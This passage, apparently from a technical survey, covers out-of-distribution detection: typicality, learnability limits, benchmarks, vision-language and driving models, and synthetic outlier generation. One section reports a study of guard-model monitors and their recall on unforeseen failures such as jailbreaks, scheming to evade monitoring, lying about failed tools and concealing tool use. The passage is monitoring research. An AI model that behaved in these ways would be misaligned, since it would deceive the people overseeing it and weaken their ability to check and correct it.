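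Part of the explanation is that density is highest where the data are most concentrated, which is not necessarily where most of the data lie. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 25 tails. But there are so many sequences with about 25 tails that nearly every real run is one of them, and a run of 100 heads would be very surprising.

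*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposed flagging inputs outside the typical set, the region that contains nearly all the probability. The method worked in many of the difficult cases, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. Li and colleagues add that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. For example, almost all points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions lie far from its centre, so the centre is atypical when measured by that distance, even though the average of its coordinates, zero, is typical.

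Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models instead. They think it reasonable to assume that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, though they accept that this can't be tested. If it holds, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density and so detect them perfectly.

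Their arithmetic shows that a small error can ruin this. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have zero probability. A model mistakenly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the unfamiliar images. Each familiar image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each unfamiliar image has a probability of one in a million. The model generates familiar images 99% of the time, yet it rates every unfamiliar image as more probable than any familiar one.

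*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* offers a reason for such errors in flows, the family of models that includes Glow. These models learn more about how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is similar across many kinds of image, than about what the image shows.

Li and colleagues doubt that better models would be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it also flags familiar inputs far below 0. A model that wrongly centres the familiar inputs far below 0 fits them very badly, but its AUROC is 0.92 because it ranks larger numbers as more unfamiliar.

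This example depends on the two distributions overlapping, which Zhang and colleagues consider implausible for these image datasets. But Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. As they deliberately worsened a density model of ImageNet features, it became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a diffusion model, a more recent type of image generator, which did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures.

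### What an algorithm can learn from familiar examples

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every detector, whether or not it uses a generative model. A detector gives each input a single score, and many different inputs usually share the same score. Shifting probability among inputs that share a score can produce a new distribution of inputs without changing the distribution of scores. At any threshold, the detector then flags inputs from the new distribution exactly as often as familiar ones.

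For example, suppose familiar inputs form a round cloud of points, densest at the centre, and a detector scores each new input by the density of the cloud at that point. If every point moves around the centre, keeping its distance, until all the points lie on one diagonal line, no score changes, because the density depends only on distance from the centre. A person would immediately see the difference. Another detector could catch this change, but it would miss others.

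Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when more familiar data can bring a detector close to the best possible performance. Their algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled familiar examples and produces a rule that either gives an input one of the known labels or rejects it as unfamiliar. A domain $D$ consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the share of each. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if some algorithm satisfies

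$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every domain in the set. $R_D$ is the average loss from mistakes, and the second term is the lowest loss achievable by any rule in the available collection $\mathcal{H}$. The same bound $\varepsilon(n)$ has to hold for all the domains, including those whose unfamiliar inputs the algorithm has never met.

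Overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes this impossible under fairly mild conditions. Suppose inputs come in three forms, A, B and C. Familiar inputs are half A and half B, while unfamiliar ones are half B and half C. B might be a dark shape in the distance that could be either a car or an unlisted machine. Any sensible rule accepts A and rejects C, but the best decision about B depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

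| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Error if the rule accepts B | Error if the rule rejects B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The algorithm is trained only on familiar examples of A and B, which cannot be used to determine the share. Whichever decision it makes, its error is 40 percentage points above the minimum in one of the rows, even with a larger sample. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn detection over the set of all domains, except in trivial cases.

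Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. Their second impossibility theorem covers rules of limited flexibility when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Roughly, unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of the gaps between familiar ones, and such rules cannot exclude every possible gap. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and then a large enough network suffices. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

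Restricting which inputs can appear gives more useful results. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single rule can come as close as desired to the best performance on familiar inputs and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar input at once. In the example, the rule "accept A and B, reject everything else" would meet the condition if unfamiliar inputs could only take the form C.

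Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though it does not depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. Familiar data cannot determine the best ranking, which treats A as more suspicious than B if the unfamiliar inputs mostly resemble A, and does the reverse if they mostly resemble B.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, regard these results as too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which roughly allows the amount of data needed to differ from case to case. Under this standard, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. However, an engineer who does not know which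 case applies may not know how much data is enough.

### How arbitrary is novelty in practice?

Defenders of detection can reply that the impossible cases are artificial, since a car on the road will not encounter inputs rearranged to preserve its detector's scores. Fang and colleagues make a version of this argument themselves. They show that detection is learnable with a suitable model when a clear gap separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, as with digits shown to a classifier of animals. They leave open how far detection is possible when the two resemble each other.

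Safety engineers also limit the problem by declaring where a system may operate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the operational design domain. The domain defines which situations the safety claims cover. A Chinese road sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may still be unfamiliar to the model. The car must still detect when it has left the domain.

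Benchmarks give a rough idea of how well detectors recognise new inputs that nobody designed to fool them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on unseen classes, divided into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near classes are other kinds of object, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. The table gives the AUROC for five methods that work with an already trained classifier. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the closest training examples in feature space, and ASH simplifies the network's features before computing a score.

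| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The far results support the defenders, since on ImageNet ASH ranks a far image as more unfamiliar than a familiar one 96% of the time. For near classes the figure is only 78%, or 82% when the network has trained on artificially altered copies of its images. The gap on ImageNet is partly due to the benchmark's design, which sorts datasets into near and far by how difficult detectors found them. None of the five methods is best on every benchmark, and ASH, the best on ImageNet, is the worst on CIFAR-10.

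These results also suggest that artificial cases are not the only ones that cause trouble. Near classes consist of photographs of ordinary things, like the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to their classifier. A flooded street with cars and houses may resemble familiar road scenes more than a page of digits resembles a cat.

The benchmark also has a harder test, in which the familiar images include blurred, redrawn and otherwise altered pictures of the known classes. A detector has to accept a blurred photograph of an animal from a known class and still flag a sharp photograph of an animal outside those classes. The test was very difficult for every method tried.

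## Is a tsunami still new to a model trained on the web?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from photographs with a short list of labels. Many newer models learn from text, images and video from the web, which include many examples of tsunamis. These models can name a tsunami without a fixed label set, and some can generate driving scenes that include disasters. One could therefore object that novel events are no longer a problem, because such a model already has a concept for almost anything a car might encounter.

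### Scoring an image against any phrase

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers $v$, and the other turns a phrase into a list $t$ of the same length. Training on images and their captions brings the lists of matching pairs closer together and pushes the others apart. To classify an image, the model compares $v$ with the list $t_i$ for each candidate phrase:

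$$s_i = \frac{v \cdot t_i}{\|v\|\,\|t_i\|}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The similarity $s_i$ is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a small constant, here 0.01. Suppose a photograph of the wave has similarities of 0.22 to "car", 0.21 to "pedestrian", 0.20 to "cyclist" and 0.19 to "clear road". The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, as in the first example of a four-label classifier. If someone adds the phrase "tsunami" and its similarity is 0.27, it gets a probability of 0.99 without any retraining or new photographs.

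An image-text model can choose only from phrases that someone has listed, and Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that this finite list brings back the closed label set. They tested six such models on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, once with all thousand class names on the list and once with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second run was wrong. They set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run. Roughly half of the answers above the threshold were errors from the second run. Their counts imply that, even with the best confidence score for each model, the threshold accepted between 53% and 69% of the photographs whose class was missing.

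The test is hard because removing one dog breed leaves many similar breeds on the list. Miller and colleagues tried adding more real nouns to the list, but this made the models worse both at naming familiar objects and at rejecting objects whose names were missing. They also tried adding 2,500 nonsense words such as "braxl", so that an unfamiliar image could match one of those instead of a real class. This more than halved the errors on missing classes for one model, ImageBind, but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary task from 76.8% to 68.4%.

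Multimodal language models, which take images and answer in free text, need no list of class names. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models to name what ImageNet photographs showed, then matched each answer to the class name closest in meaning. The answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched ImageNet's original labels 71% of the time and the team's corrected labels 78% of the time.

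They also gave the models all thousand names and told them to choose one. Human annotators had found 1,345 photographs that contained none of the thousand classes. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 16.4% of these, compared with 5.3% of all the photographs. For Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the figures were 24.2% and 10.5%. The models were more likely to break the instruction when no listed answer was right, so an answer outside the list could serve as a warning. But GPT-4o still chose a wrong label from the list for about five in six of these photographs. An engineer who connects such a model to software that accepts only certain labels reintroduces the limits of a fixed label set.

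### What "unfamiliar" can mean

A researcher can check whether a category is missing from the training data of an ImageNet classifier. But many web-trained models have undisclosed training data, and the data are too varied to divide into a complete list of categories. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the usual test of novelty, whether an object belongs to an unseen class, no longer makes sense for these models. It instead counts an object as unfamiliar if the model has probably learned its connection to words poorly, because the object is either incidental to the scene or unusual in form.

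Their measure of this connection is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an image $x$ and a description $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose 1% of all captions mention a bicycle. If half the captions for images like this one mention it, the value is $\log 50$, or about 3.9. If the bicycle is small and in the background, perhaps only 2% do, and the value is 0.7. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for the whole web, so Lin and colleagues estimate the connection from the similarity scores of image-text models. They collected about 40,000 pairs of an image and an object with weak connections, and ten recent models did markedly worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones. The selection partly guarantees this result, since it favors objects that similar models already found hard. But a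 tsunami could plausibly pose the same difficulty, because brown water at bumper height, full of planks and seen through a windscreen, may look little like the pictures that people caption "tsunami".

Familiarity is also a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that image-text models need exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal gain in accuracy. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by ten percentage points, gaining another ten would take 10,000 examples in total. Accuracy was lowest for concepts that never appeared in the training data.

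The best evidence for the objection concerns changes in appearance. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that older tests of robustness used blur, noise and compression, which are all common in web images. They devised six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers at naming the object in each image. These models could cope with images unlike those in their training data, but every image still belonged to one of the 16 categories on offer.

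### Web-trained features as a monitor

A car's engineers can avoid the question of what the web contains by asking only whether a scene is unfamiliar to the car's own software. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used vision foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad image collections, to turn street scenes into features. Their familiar scenes were the training images from Cityscapes, a collection researchers often use to train driving software. They fitted a density model to the features of these images and used it to score new ones.

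The experiment tested four families of foundation models with five ways of scoring the features. The unfamiliar images were photographs of real road obstacles from the Lost and Found dataset, and Cityscapes scenes with objects painted in by a generative model. The table gives each monitor's FPR95 (lower is better).

| Monitor | Real obstacles | Painted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score of a network trained on Cityscapes | 97% | 97% |
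| Nearest neighbours in that network's features | 78% | 91% |
| ImageNet-trained features with a normalising flow | 44% | 53% |
| Grounding DINO features with a normalising flow | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows use the same network design and density model, so most of the difference probably comes from the broader training. Grounding DINO detects objects from written descriptions, but Keser and colleagues used only its image features, without any text input. The flow did much better here than the flows in the previous section, which modelled raw pixels.

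These are the best results from many combinations. A monitor that used the same Grounding DINO features with a simpler score, the average similarity to the training images, missed 47% of the real obstacles and 83% of the painted objects. An engineer choosing a monitor before a novel event occurs would not know which combination to use. A monitor may also have detected traces of the painting process, which would make the 2% too optimistic.

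A high score also doesn't show what is wrong. The same monitor flagged dense artificial fog almost perfectly, although fog leaves the correct labels unchanged. The score can still be useful as a general warning. Keser and colleagues used software to label every pixel in images of Indian street scenes, then kept only the quarter of images that looked most familiar. The average overlap between the software's regions and the correct ones rose from 43.6% to 49.4%.

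### Guard models and failures they were not trained on

Language models are a closer test of the objection, because their training text can describe a danger in great detail. A guard model is a classifier that labels another language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers usually make one by taking a model pretrained on web text and training it further on labelled conversations.

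*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies how guard models handle kinds of failure that their developers did not foresee. Existing guard models have trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The team therefore trained its own guard models on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and built a benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), from seven kinds of failure that this set left out. An automated search for these failures in the training data found few matches, most of them false positives.

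They then added OOD detectors to the guard model. One used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations from those for familiar safe conversations. Another used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The combined score was

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ was set to the largest value that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven new failures did not influence it. Each method used a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters.

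| Kind of unsafe conversation | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Concealing the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to evade monitoring | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
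| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Together, the detectors raised average recall on the new kinds from 31% to 39%. Feng and colleagues report a rise from 39% to 45%, because their average also includes the familiar kinds. The detectors hardly helped with lying about tools or with insecure code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few surprising words in a false report about a tool barely change it.

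The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. As a control for harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. But somebody has to notice each kind of harmless novelty and supply examples of it before the monitor can distinguish it from danger.

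With Qwen2.5, another family of models, adding detectors to a small guard model made up for its size. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 29.9% on the new kinds, while a guard with 32 billion parameters reached 28.5% alone. Adding the Mahalanobis distance detector raised the larger guard's recall to 37.1%.

### Why reading about a danger was not enough

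The underlying models' pretraining text probably included jailbreaks, flattery and insecure code. But Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from its later training. In their training set, for example, calls to software tools always succeeded and were labelled "safe". When a tool failed in the test and the assistant told the user it had worked, the guard model still classified the conversation as safe. The pretrained model may well have represented the difference between a true report and a false one, but no training example linked that difference to the label "unsafe".

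Feng and colleagues looked at the internal activations of their largest Qwen guard and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Several of the new failures also lay close to that line. Their explanation is that a model can collapse distinctions that don't matter for its training task. Similarly, the cat-and-dog classifier had no reason to use a feature for wings.

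Using activations from the original pretrained Gemma, before the guard training, did not recover these distinctions. With those activations, the guard and Mahalanobis detector together had an average recall of 32.1% on the new kinds, against 38.1% with activations from the guard model. A Gemma model trained to follow instructions did worse still when it rated each conversation against written principles. It gave low ratings to some familiar safe conversations, which forced a strict threshold, and its average recall on the new kinds was 13.6%. Both families of models date from 2024, and larger recent models may be better at this.

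More varied training helped with some failures. The team trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven new kinds, then tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six guards on one extra kind each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. This separates the benefit of variety from that of having one similar kind in the training data. For scheming, the single guard caught 82% and the six together caught 58%. For jailbreaks, the single guard caught 61% and the six caught 69%. For insecure code, both figures were below 2%.

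### From recognising a hazard to avoiding it

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and produces a path for the vehicle. Its developers start with a model trained broadly on the web and train it further on driving. Identifying a hazard in the written reasoning should help the model choose a path, provided that the path depends on that reasoning.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 driving scenes from Germany. Google's Gemini model painted one hazard into each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving against the traffic or a fallen cyclist. Each driving model processed both the original and the altered scene. Gemini then compared the two outputs, without being told what the hazard was, and gave a separate score from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether the model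 identified the hazard in words and stated a suitable intention, whether it changed the path in a sensible direction, and whether words and path agreed with each other and with the hazard. Only a score of 2 counted as a success.

One of the models was Alpamayo-1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. The team trained the other three with different rewards.

| Model | Words respond | Path responds | Words and path agree |
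|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Rewarded for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for reasoning like the expert examples | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for a path and for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

In one scene with a painted cyclist, the model rewarded for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing, while the model rewarded for consistency braked.

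Foutter and colleagues describe its result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the percentages correspond to five scenes compared with three. Five is not far above the number expected by chance. If the words responded in 18.2% of the 66 scenes and the path independently responded in 31.8%, both would respond in about four.

This model also responded more often in its path than in its words, so a car can sometimes react sensibly to something it has not named. All four models failed to respond properly in words in more than 80% of the scenes, even though fires and cyclists are familiar concepts. The mismatch between words and path is therefore only part of the failure, because often the model did not apply the concept to the scene in the first place.

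The models may do better in real driving than the absolute figures suggest. None of them had trained on AI-generated images, and the test scored planned paths without letting a car follow them and react to what happened next. Gemini both generated the hazards and judged the responses, though the team had first adjusted Gemini's instructions using scenes that people had scored.

Captions and news reports on the web can teach a model what a tsunami is, so an engineer probably doesn't have to think of the word in advance. The model still has to recognize a tsunami from a partial view of dirty water between parked cars, and then decide how to drive. Captions and news reports do not contain steering commands, and ordinary driving data contain almost no examples of a car turning round to escape a tsunami.

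## How are unfamiliar inputs generated from the known data?

Engineers who lack examples of unfamiliar inputs can generate them with a program and train the classifier to tell them from its real training data. These generated examples are called synthetic outliers, and they can be pictures or points in the network's feature space. Outlier exposure with real photographs requires a large outside collection, from which somebody has to remove every image that belongs to a known class. A generator avoids that work, but it needs a rule for what counts as unfamiliar, and that rule usually has to be based on the known data alone.

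### Why random pixels are of little use

The simplest generator picks every colour value at random between 0 and 255. Neighbouring values in such a picture differ by about 85 on average. In a photograph they usually differ much less, because neighbouring pixels tend to show the same surface. A network can recognise noise from these large differences alone, without learning anything about objects. This may be why training on noise, as Hein and colleagues did, did not lower confidence on photographs of unlisted objects.

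A more useful outlier shares most of its properties with a known class, so the classifier has to learn the few that differ. If it shares all of them, it is a familiar example with the wrong label, and training on it makes the classifier less confident in correct answers. Researchers therefore try to generate outliers at the edge of the known classes, but they disagree about where that edge is and how to reach it.

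### Early methods with adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into pictures, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a picture is real. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues gave the generator a second goal:

$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid G(z))\big)\big]$$

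The first term is low when the discriminator classifies the picture as real. The second, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the classifier's probabilities $p$ are from a uniform distribution $U$ over the labels. Noise makes the first term high and a typical picture of a known class makes the second high, so the pictures with the lowest total should lie near the edge of the known data. Meanwhile, the classifier is trained to give all labels similar probabilities on the generated pictures.

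The results were unreliable. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) later tested the method in *VOS*, using CIFAR-10 and two network designs. With one design it reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that the energy score reached without any outliers. With the other it reached 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

Lawrence Neal and colleagues, also in 2018, started from real pictures. Their program encoded a picture as a point in the generator's input space, then searched for a nearby point whose picture the classifier scored low for every known class. A handwritten 3 might become a shape that resembles a 3 but is no longer any digit. They called these pictures counterfactual images and trained the classifier to put them in an extra "unknown" class.

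*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) uses the discriminator as the detector, since it has already learned to separate known data from fakes. A perfect generator would produce fakes identical to the known data and leave the discriminator nothing to detect, so training has to stop before that happens. Kong and Ramanan tried keeping the last version of the discriminator and the version with the lowest training error, but neither worked, and they had to choose the version that best recognised a set of real outliers. They also found that generating features was easier than generating pixels and generally worked better.

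Kong and Ramanan tested OpenGAN on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 20 of its 200 categories as known classes and the other 180 as unknown. OpenGAN's AUROC was 0.91 with features and 0.80 with pixels, compared with 0.59 for Neal's method and 0.58 for plain softmax confidence. The outliers used to choose the discriminator came from the same 180 categories, which favours OpenGAN. But in a second experiment, they chose the discriminator with one kind of outlier, such as handwritten digits, and tested it on another, such as street scenes, and the feature version's AUROC stayed above 0.93.

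It did worse at finding unlisted objects, such as strollers, in street scenes. Its AUROC was 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 of softmax confidence. A simple classifier trained on real pixels from unlisted objects reached 0.86, and adding generated features to the real examples raised this to 0.89. Kong and Ramanan acknowledge that their method could fail in the real world if the training outliers differ too much from those that appear later.

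### Sampling the edge of a class in feature space

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates outliers from the features of known classes, without a GAN or real outliers. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own centre and a spread that all classes share. For each class, it draws 10,000 random points from the Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. A small additional network takes the energy score of each point and learns to tell real features from outliers. The classifier trains on this task and its ordinary one together, so the energy rises for outliers and falls for familiar inputs.

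Two dimensions are enough to show what this produces. Take a known class whose features form a unit Gaussian, a round cloud centred on the origin with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The chance that a draw falls farther than $r$ from the centre is

$$P(\text{distance} > r) = e^{-r^2/2}$$

For $r = 3$ this is 0.011, so about 111 of 10,000 draws fall beyond radius 3. If those draws become the outliers, they form a ring. Half of them lie between 3 and 3.22 from the centre, and 97% lie within 4. Only about one batch of 10,000 in 27 contains any point beyond 5. (The single least likely draw, which VOS would keep, typically lies about 4.3 from the centre.)

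Now suppose an unseen class forms a similar cloud centred at (10, 0), far outside the ring. The rule "flag everything beyond 3" catches practically all of it, while "flag everything between 3 and 5" catches almost none. Both rules fit the known data and the ring equally well, so training on the outliers does not favour the first. A network may well learn the first rule anyway because it is simpler, but that depends on how the network extrapolates.

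Another unseen class might be centred at (1, 0), overlapping the known one. Only 4.4% of it lies beyond radius 3, so even the better rule misses more than 95% of it. Moving the ring inwards would catch more of the new class but also reject many familiar inputs. To tell the two classes apart, the network would need a feature it doesn't have.

Real feature spaces have many more dimensions, so the ring is thin relative to its radius. In a unit Gaussian with 128 dimensions, a typical draw lies about 11.3 from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies at about 14, only 24% farther out. *VMF-GOS* (2026) still uses this idea, placing features on the surface of a sphere and sampling outliers from a "low-likelihood annulus" around each class.

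Du and colleagues tested VOS on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. One detector was trained to recognize ten categories of road objects from Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of driving footage. On unfamiliar objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, VOS had an FPR95 of 44%, compared with 60% for the energy score alone and 57% for Lee's GAN.

They also compared different kinds of outlier, using a detector trained on the 20 everyday categories of PASCAL VOC and unfamiliar objects from COCO.

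| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 0.837 |
| Blends of two known pictures | 0.612 to 0.640 |
| Known features with noise added | 0.667 to 0.680 |
| Parts of pictures that the detector treated as background | 0.635 to 0.773 |
| GAN pictures | 0.837 |
| Random noise in feature space | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |
| Real photographs of other objects | 0.902 |

Random noise helped a little here, at least when it replaced features rather than pixels. Only the outliers most like the known data did serious harm. Real photographs still worked slightly better than VOS.

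### Turning outliers into pictures

A person cannot tell by looking at a point in feature space whether it represents anything unfamiliar. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore turns such points into pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on five billion captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a list of numbers that represents a text prompt.

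Dream-OOD, a method by Du and colleagues, first trains an image network so that the features of each photograph point in the same direction as the vector for its class name. This puts photographs and prompts in one space. The method then selects photographs at the edge of their class, where the $k$-th nearest neighbour is unusually far away. It adds random noise to the features of each selected photograph several times and keeps the result farthest from the known data. Stable Diffusion then generates a picture from this point instead of from the class name. Du and colleagues made 1,000 pictures per class and trained the classifier to separate them from real photographs.

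More noise made the pictures generated for the class "jellyfish" look less and less like jellyfish. With too much noise, the outliers were so far from the class that they no longer helped to draw a tight boundary around it.

A simpler alternative to Dream-OOD is to prompt Stable Diffusion with the names of other categories. In a test with 100 ImageNet categories (ImageNet-100) as the known classes and prompts drawn from the remaining 900, this alternative had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.920 for Dream-OOD and 0.895 for the energy score with no outliers. Using pictures of real but unrelated objects was therefore worse than using no outliers in this test, which supports generating outliers near the edge of the known data.

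### BOOD: pushing features across a boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, object that a point in a thinly populated part of feature space is not necessarily close to a decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. They keep Dream-OOD's shared space of photographs and prompts but choose the points differently:

1. For the features $z$ of each photograph with label $y$, take small steps that increase the classifier's error $\ell$ on the correct label, and count the steps until its answer changes:

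$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

2. Keep the 5% of photographs that needed the fewest steps.
3. Push their features across the boundary and two steps farther.
4. Turn the results into pictures with Stable Diffusion, and train the classifier on them as in Dream-OOD.

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\alpha$ is the step size, which Liao and colleagues set to 0.015. Suppose there is only one feature and the boundary is at 0. A photograph with a feature value of 0.04 crosses the boundary on the third step, reaching −0.005, while one at 0.5 needs 34 steps. BOOD would keep the first photograph and move it two more steps, to −0.035.

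Both the choice of photographs and the push mattered. On CIFAR-100, the full method had an FPR95 of 10.7%. When Liao and colleagues pushed randomly chosen features instead, it rose to 44.3%. When they chose features near the boundary but did not push them, the FPR95 was 99.6% and the AUROC was 0.078, far worse than guessing. We would expect this if the unpushed features produced pictures of the known classes, because the classifier would then learn to reject familiar inputs.

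The method's reasoning is questionable because a feature that crosses the boundary between two known classes may still belong to a known class. For example, a cat feature that crosses into the region for dogs may become a dog feature. Liao and colleagues found that pushing too far did begin to turn the pictures into other classes. They compared the detectors that resulted from pushing zero to five extra steps, and two steps worked best. That comparison requires real unfamiliar images, as OpenGAN's choice of discriminator did.

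### GOOD: steering the generator with a classifier

*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises any use of altered prompts. A small change to the numbers that encode a prompt can change the image greatly or hardly at all, and it mostly changes what the image shows, not its style or setting. Their method instead intervenes while the diffusion model is generating the image.

At each step $t$, the model has a noisy picture $x_t$ and an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the finished one. GOOD gives the estimate to an ordinary classifier of the known classes, computes an unfamiliarity score $u$, and works out which small changes to the picture would raise it. It then adds those changes to the model's next picture. Leaving out some scaling factors, the rule is

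$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) + \rho\,\nabla_{x_t} u(\hat{x}_0) + \mu\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} u(\hat{x}_0)$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\mu$ set how strongly the classifier influences the image. The score is either the energy or the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example in feature space. Using energy tends to make the whole scene abstract, while using distance keeps the scene realistic but gives the object odd details. The prompt still names a known class, so generation starts near that class and moves away from it. In the images for "hen", the changes often affected the comb, feathers and claws, which the classifier relies on to recognise hens.

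Weak steering produces ordinary pictures of a known class, such as hens, and strong steering produces pictures that are too easy to reject. Gao and colleagues therefore mixed many strengths instead of looking for a single best one. They needed 23,000 pictures for ImageNet-100, where Dream-OOD and BOOD used 100,000.

### How large are the gains?

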